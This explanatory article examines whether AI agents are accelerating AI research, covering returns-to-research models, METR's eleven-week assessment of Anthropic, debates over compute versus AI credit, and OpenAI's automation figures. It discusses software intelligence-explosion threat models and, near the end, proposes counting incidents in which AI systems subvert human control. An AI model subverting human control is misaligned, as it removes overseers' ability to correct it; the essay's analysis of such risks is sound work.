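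Ways of avoiding expensive tests may help only for a while, though. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a growth spurt in which agents improve only the parts of training where improvements take few resources to verify. The other parts then limit the overall gain, as Amdahl's law predicts, and progress slows until agents can improve those too.

Allowing for compute limits, Davidson puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10% to 40%. He defines it as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, with no new hardware. (Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were additional compute.)

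### Would the feedback loop sustain itself?

A single speed-up, even a large one, does not make progress accelerate indefinitely. For that, each improvement has to add enough research effort to bring the next one sooner, although new ideas become harder to find. Economists describe this with a second formula:

rate of improvement = θ × A^(1−β) × (research effort)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, and θ is a constant. β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, and λ measures how much effort is lost when many researchers work at once. The ratio r = λ ÷ β is called the returns to research. If agents do all the work and can fully replace compute, progress accelerates when r is above 1 and fades when it is below.

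*The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), an analysis for Epoch AI, estimates r for three fields of AI from the number of published papers and the rate of progress. Its central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, but they are so uncertain that r could be below 1 in two of the three fields. GovAI calculates that if r stayed at these levels and nothing else held research back, full automation would make progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

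Compute can reverse this result. If σ is 1, only labour's share of research effort grows, so r has to be multiplied by labour's weight. Ho and Whitfill estimated the weights from OpenAI's 2024 spending of $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, which makes compute 59% of the total. Counting only research staff and making other adjustments raises compute's share to about 75%. If compute's share is two-thirds, a middle value, labour's weight is one-third and r falls to between 0.4 and 0.63. Progress would then fade unless compute also grew. The conclusion is stronger if σ is below 1. According to Whitfill and Wu, progress could then explode only if discoveries made further discoveries so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion, which they consider implausible.

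These calculations have serious weaknesses. The formula comes from studies of whole economies, where inputs grow by a few percent a year, but agents could increase research labour many times over in one year. Published papers are a poor measure of research effort because ideas spread between fields. The formula also has no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many brilliant researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes, since they would still have to wait for experiments.

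*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, first released in July 2026, examines how much research effort a slightly better model adds, which avoids choosing an elasticity. The paper measures capability on an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. Making algorithms about 15% more efficient raises a model's score by roughly one point. In recent years algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year, so the paper assumes that 15% more research effort makes algorithms 15% more efficient. Self-improvement therefore sustains itself if each extra point increases research effort by at least 15%.

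The paper puts the recent figure at about 9%. Anthropic's staff reported that the company's AI had made them four times as productive, and the index had risen by 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. An increase of 9% per point, repeated 16 times, multiplies productivity by about four. The economists think the fourfold estimate is too high, which would put the true figure further below the threshold. But they also think the benefit per point is growing, so the average may understate the current value. Their calculation predates METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, which drew on internal data.

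The same paper contains a formula that links the loop directly to the cost of testing:

increase in research effort per point = q × s

Here s is the share of research spending that goes on running AI agents, and q is the value of a one-point improvement compared with running more copies. Older estimates put q between 0.15 and 0.3, so one point is worth as much as 15% to 30% more copies. To reach the 15% threshold, a company would have to spend half its research budget on running agents if q is 0.3, and all of it if q is 0.15, leaving nothing for experiments. The more a company must spend on testing, the weaker the feedback from better agents.

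Companies do not publish s. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so s was probably rising quickly from a low level. Whether it keeps rising depends on σ. If labour and compute are substitutes, labour takes a growing share of the budget as it gets cheaper. If they are complements, labour's share eventually falls as labour becomes more abundant, because the company needs the money for experiments, and the loop would then weaken just as agents became very capable.

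Other forecasters disagree about how far the loop is from the threshold. The figures of 9% and 15% suggest that the loop would have to be 1.7 times as strong to reach it. The futurist Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, puts the gap at roughly 5 to 10 times, though he still expects very rapid progress. Two of the nine economists are more cautious about ruling out an explosion, writing in a note for METR that the evidence for any one bottleneck, including experiments, is not overwhelming and that a long and rapid acceleration remains possible. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI labour replaces human labour but leaves the role of experiment compute to future research.

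Testing takes time as well as money. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can approach infinity at a finite date only if the time needed for each round of improvement shrinks rapidly towards zero. This cannot happen if every improvement requires a new three-month frontier training run, although growth could still be faster than exponential. Companies can shorten the rounds by improving an existing model through post-training, but it is unclear how far that can go.

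A shortage of compute might also change what researchers look for. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable past improvements helped large models much more than small ones, which suggests that progress would slow if training runs stopped growing. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that companies may have found such improvements because they were building ever larger models and had little reason to look for anything else. With a fixed supply of chips, agents could instead look for ways to make better use of small training runs, and they would have enough compute to test those ideas at the scale the company would use.

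## What do measurements inside AI companies show?

The formulas in the previous section depend on numbers that outsiders mostly have to guess, such as how much agents speed up researchers and how much compute goes into experiments. AI companies have much better data on both. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic let an outside evaluator examine some of its data, and both Anthropic and OpenAI published their own figures.

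### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

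In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considered this estimate very uncertain and would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI benchmark index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

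The estimate also depends on which models are included. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been understated, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, so people who looked only at public releases would have seen less acceleration.

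The index covers tasks with clear answers, the kind AI should learn fastest according to Wei's verifier's law. METR is unsure how far the result extends to messier work. It also notes that Anthropic's models are close to the top score on a growing number of the benchmarks, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. But AI could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life". If METR is right, agents can greatly speed up a company's research before they can lead its most important parts.

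### The evidence Anthropic removed

The resources needed for testing do not seem to have stopped this acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (Barlark, 2026), an article written by an AI model, reports that METR saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the same period.

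Readers cannot check the reasoning behind this forecast because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, other intermediate measurements and forecasts for future models. It said it was protecting confidential details that might help other AI developers move faster.

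The full evidence would not have settled everything. According to METR, much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. METR's judgement still deserves some weight because its team saw far more than anyone else outside the company. METR also had an incentive to be careful about criticising Anthropic because, as it acknowledges, it could lose access to companies in future if it complained about redactions.

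Anthropic said in its public August report that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public wording was accurate for 1.97, but it would have led most readers to imagine a lower number.

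### Does the credit belong to AI or to compute?

Tadepalli challenged METR's 80% figure in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (November 2026). Tadepalli starts from the model in which research effort is labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If agents make researchers more productive, the researchers have more ideas ready to test, so each extra unit of experiment compute becomes more valuable and a sensible company would buy more of it.

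In this model, the value of one more unit of compute is proportional to (labour ÷ compute)^0.55. Suppose agents double the effective amount of labour. An extra unit of compute is then worth 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as much as before. If its price has not changed, the company should keep buying until compute has doubled too. The total speed-up is:

2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 1.46 × 1.37 = 2

On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55% of the combined effect of labour and compute, and compute 45%. If that split is applied to METR's 80%, AI accounts for 44% of the whole acceleration (0.80 × 55%) and experiment compute for 36% (0.80 × 45%). Other factors account for the remaining 20%.

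METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but that finding does not cover the compute used for experiments. Employees' comments fit Tadepalli's argument. One said that people could now "spam 10 ideas" and see which worked, and another reported being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". Tadepalli thinks METR may be right that experiment compute is not a bottleneck, because Anthropic can buy more of it.

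The weakest assumption is the constant price. A company that wants more experiments has to buy scarce chips or take them from training runs and customers, and each additional chip may cost more than the last. If the price of an extra unit rises by a factor of *m* whenever compute doubles, the model gives:

AI's share of the joint effect = (0.55 + log₂ *m*) ÷ (1 + log₂ *m*)

The joint effect is the part of the acceleration due to AI and experiment compute together. The table is based on the assumption that this part is 80% of the total, as in Tadepalli's main calculation.

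| Rise in price when compute doubles | AI's share of the joint effect | AI's share of the whole | Compute's share of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 44% | 36% |
| 1.5 times | 72% | 57% | 23% |
| 2 times | 78% | 62% | 18% |
| 2.5 times | 81% | 64% | 16% |
| 4 times | 85% | 68% | 12% |

Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the joint effect would reach 80% only if the price rose about 2.5 times with each doubling. As the table shows, that is about 64% of the whole if other factors still explain a fifth. If labour and compute are complements, as the employees' comments suggest, AI's share stays below 75% even when the price quadruples.

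Anthropic might also have been slow to move compute into experiments. For AI to account for 80% of the joint effect, the company would need to have made less than a third of the optimal shift after a full year. Tadepalli finds this hard to believe of a company that must think about its compute constantly. A much larger weight on labour would also support METR's case, but OpenAI's 2024 spending is evidence against one. Ho and Whitfill used that spending to derive a 59% weight on compute, which would make AI's share of the joint effect only 33%.

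The argument shows what a company should have done, but it doesn't show that Anthropic did it. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI describes very fast growth, but a steady fourfold rise each year would not explain why progress sped up after October 2025. To explain that, compute for experiments would have had to grow faster than before. The share of Anthropic's compute that served customers fell from about 40% in 2025 to less than a third in the first half of 2026, but that shift alone is too small to double the compute for experiments. The rest would have to come from faster purchases or from compute that would otherwise have gone to final training runs, and Anthropic has not published the figures that would show whether either happened.

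Part of the disagreement is about what crediting AI means. If Anthropic bought more compute only because agents had made it useful, METR could reasonably attribute the whole joint effect to AI, since none of it would have happened without agents. But if a law had stopped the company from expanding its experiments, doubling labour alone in the example above would have made progress 1.46 times as fast instead of twice as fast. Tadepalli therefore thinks the result strengthens the case for limiting research compute.

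The answer also affects Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, meeting it requires progress that is, or is expected to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. The doubling must also be plausibly due to AI and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold, though it agreed that the models posed little catastrophic risk. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of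 current models.

### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates this speedup in three steps.

Models become more capable through better algorithms and more training compute. Suppose the two used to contribute equally, one unit of progress a year each. If total progress doubles to four units a year and training compute still contributes only one, algorithms must contribute three, so they would have to improve three times as fast as before. Other reasonable assumptions give a figure of about 2.5, and Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for further uncertainty.

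Better algorithms come from both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiment compute stays on its old trend, labour has to grow by the square of the speed-up, so progress that is 2 to 3 times faster needs 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, which raises the labour needed to maintain the pace. Cotra's final guess is about 10 times as much labour, close to the 12 times that Anthropic's employees reported informally.

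Tadepalli's objection applies here too. If Anthropic had also tripled its experiment compute relative to the old trend, tripling labour would have been enough to triple the rate of algorithmic progress, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. The estimate of 10 therefore depends on how many extra experiments the company ran.

The employees' reports support it only weakly. In an earlier METR experiment, experienced software developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The tools were much worse then and the developers had less practice with them, but the result shows how badly people can misjudge their own speed. METR avoided this problem in the pilot described earlier by randomly assigning people to a newer or older model and comparing their results on the same task. That method works better for an eight-hour task than for a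 year-long research programme.

Another estimate uses the amount of code produced. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In July, a METR researcher used this figure to argue that coding agents had probably more than doubled researchers' output, though others at METR disagreed. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and agents sped up only the coding. If code and other work have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 1, eight times the code multiplies a researcher's output by √8, or about 2.8.

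The estimate hardly changes with the elasticity. If the elasticity is 0.5, extra code is of little use without more of the other work, so researchers would spend less of their time coding. To produce eight times the code, they would have needed agents that made coding about 23 times as fast. That would have freed enough time for other work that their output would still have risen 2.7-fold. If the elasticity is 2, researchers would spend more of their time coding, so agents would have needed to make coding only 4.8 times as fast, and output would have risen 2.9-fold.

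The quality of the code is more important. Agents may write more lines than a person would to do the same job. In METR's earlier experiment, the central estimate was that developers wrote 1.83 times as much code per task when they could use AI. Correcting for this leaves 4.4 times as much useful code and a speed-up of about 2.1. Researchers also write programs that they would previously have skipped because each took too long to write. Many of these add little to research, which would lower the estimate further, but any help that agents give with reading, planning or interpreting results would raise it.

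Research progress speeds up less than researchers do unless they can also run more experiments. With experiment compute unchanged, a researcher speed-up of 2.8 makes progress 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8, times as fast. The corrected speed-up of 2.1 gives 1.5. These estimates are for spring 2026, so they are compatible with a doubling by October, but they are based on counts of code rather than on improvements found in models.

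Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold speed-up as AI help that is as useful as letting every technical employee do four hours of work in one, including meetings and thinking. Redwood thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models at the time met this standard. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, whose model Tadepalli used, had expected AI to make overall progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026. METR's estimate surprised many people who study the question, which is some evidence that the speed-up was larger than outsiders could infer from public data.

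### How much research does Claude lead?

Anthropic also measures the share of its research that AI systems carry out with only high-level supervision. That share rose from 1% to 26% in the five months to August 2026.

This share can't be converted directly into a speed-up. If agents had instantly finished 26% of a fixed amount of work, people would have needed 74% of the original time for the rest, a speed-up of 1.35 times. But agents also help with work that people still lead, and they may add work that nobody would have done before, which raises their share without reducing people's work. The share also depends on how the company distinguishes high-level supervision from closer direction, and on how much weight it gives a routine repair compared with a new training method.

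Forecasters have nevertheless extended the trend. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, whose projection has Claude leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The date depends heavily on the shape of the curve. A straight line through the two figures above reaches 50% in early 2027, while an S-shaped curve through the same points reaches it within two months of the August figure. Neither curve allows for the possibility that the remaining work is harder to automate, which seems likely if agents took over the easiest work first.

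Anthropic expects its figures to change if AI companies agree to slow down, as its chief executive has urged. It also plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access to its data comparable to that of its own risk assessors. These evaluators would monitor such measurements from inside the company, so the public would no longer have to rely only on Anthropic's account.

### OpenAI's figures

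In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher, also under human supervision, by March 2028.

OpenAI reports an increase in activity. Its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, and agents were succeeding more often at complex tasks. The company thinks agents are meaningfully speeding up its research, but it warns that overall progress is unlikely to keep pace with these measures because research has many other potential bottlenecks. This warning is consistent with Amdahl's law. As at other companies, people still choose which ideas to pursue.

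In November, OpenAI published a second account under the same main title. It covers inputs such as agent use and researchers' time, and outputs such as lines of code, experiments and scores on the company's own version of the Epoch AI index. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models.

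The success with training runs is useful for verification because an agent that notices a failing run early can save the compute the run would have wasted. It can also watch many runs at once. But it can't make a healthy run finish sooner or tell from one small run whether a gain will hold in a large model.

Some OpenAI researchers used up to $23,000 of coding-agent compute in a single day. At the prices assumed earlier, that would pay for about 110 of the smallest useful training runs. An agent's proposal may cost less than a dollar, but one person's agents can cost as much in a day as a substantial programme of small experiments. A company that spends this much on agents apparently expects them to do more than propose untested ideas.

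### The missing record of tests

These measurements cover speed, effort and activity. They don't show how many separate ideas a company tried, how many passed each stage of testing, or how often small tests gave misleading results. Even a count of experiments doesn't show how many ideas were tried, since a thousand runs may all test one idea with different settings.

Two hypothetical companies each used to test 1,000 ideas a year and find 20 that still helped in large models. With help from agents, each now finds 40 a year.

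| | Before agents | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas tested in small models each year | 1,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Ideas that still help in large models | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Small tests per lasting gain | 50 | 250 | 50 |

Both companies could report that progress had doubled. Company A now needs five times as many tests for each lasting gain, so its agents may be running out of good ideas, or the company may have stopped filtering out bad ones. Company B's agents have doubled their number of ideas without lowering the quality, and more testing capacity would probably bring more progress. A shortage of experiment compute would affect the two companies very differently, because Company A could drop its weakest ideas first.

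A company could publish the numbers in such a table without naming the methods. It could also report what share of the compute multipliers measured on small models held up at each larger size, and how accurately it forecast the final loss of its large runs. It probably can't report how often small tests rejected ideas that would have helped large models, because it would first have to test a random sample of the rejected ideas on large models.

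A March 2026 proposal for tracking the automation of AI research recommends several other measures, which companies or outside organisations could collect with government support. One is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as chips, rather than labour. Quarterly figures that separate experiments from final training runs would show whether Anthropic expanded its experiments as Tadepalli expects. They would also help economists estimate how easily labour can replace compute. Another measure is how researchers divide their time, which would test the assumption that they used to spend half of it coding. The proposal also recommends counting incidents in which AI systems subvert human control.

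Companies may resist publishing even totals. Anthropic redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, saying they could help competitors, and a competitor could learn something from a table of success rates too. Old figures would reveal less, and embedded evaluators could check recent ones in private, though even that access has limits. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but the company dropped this part of the assessment midway, before METR reached a conclusion.
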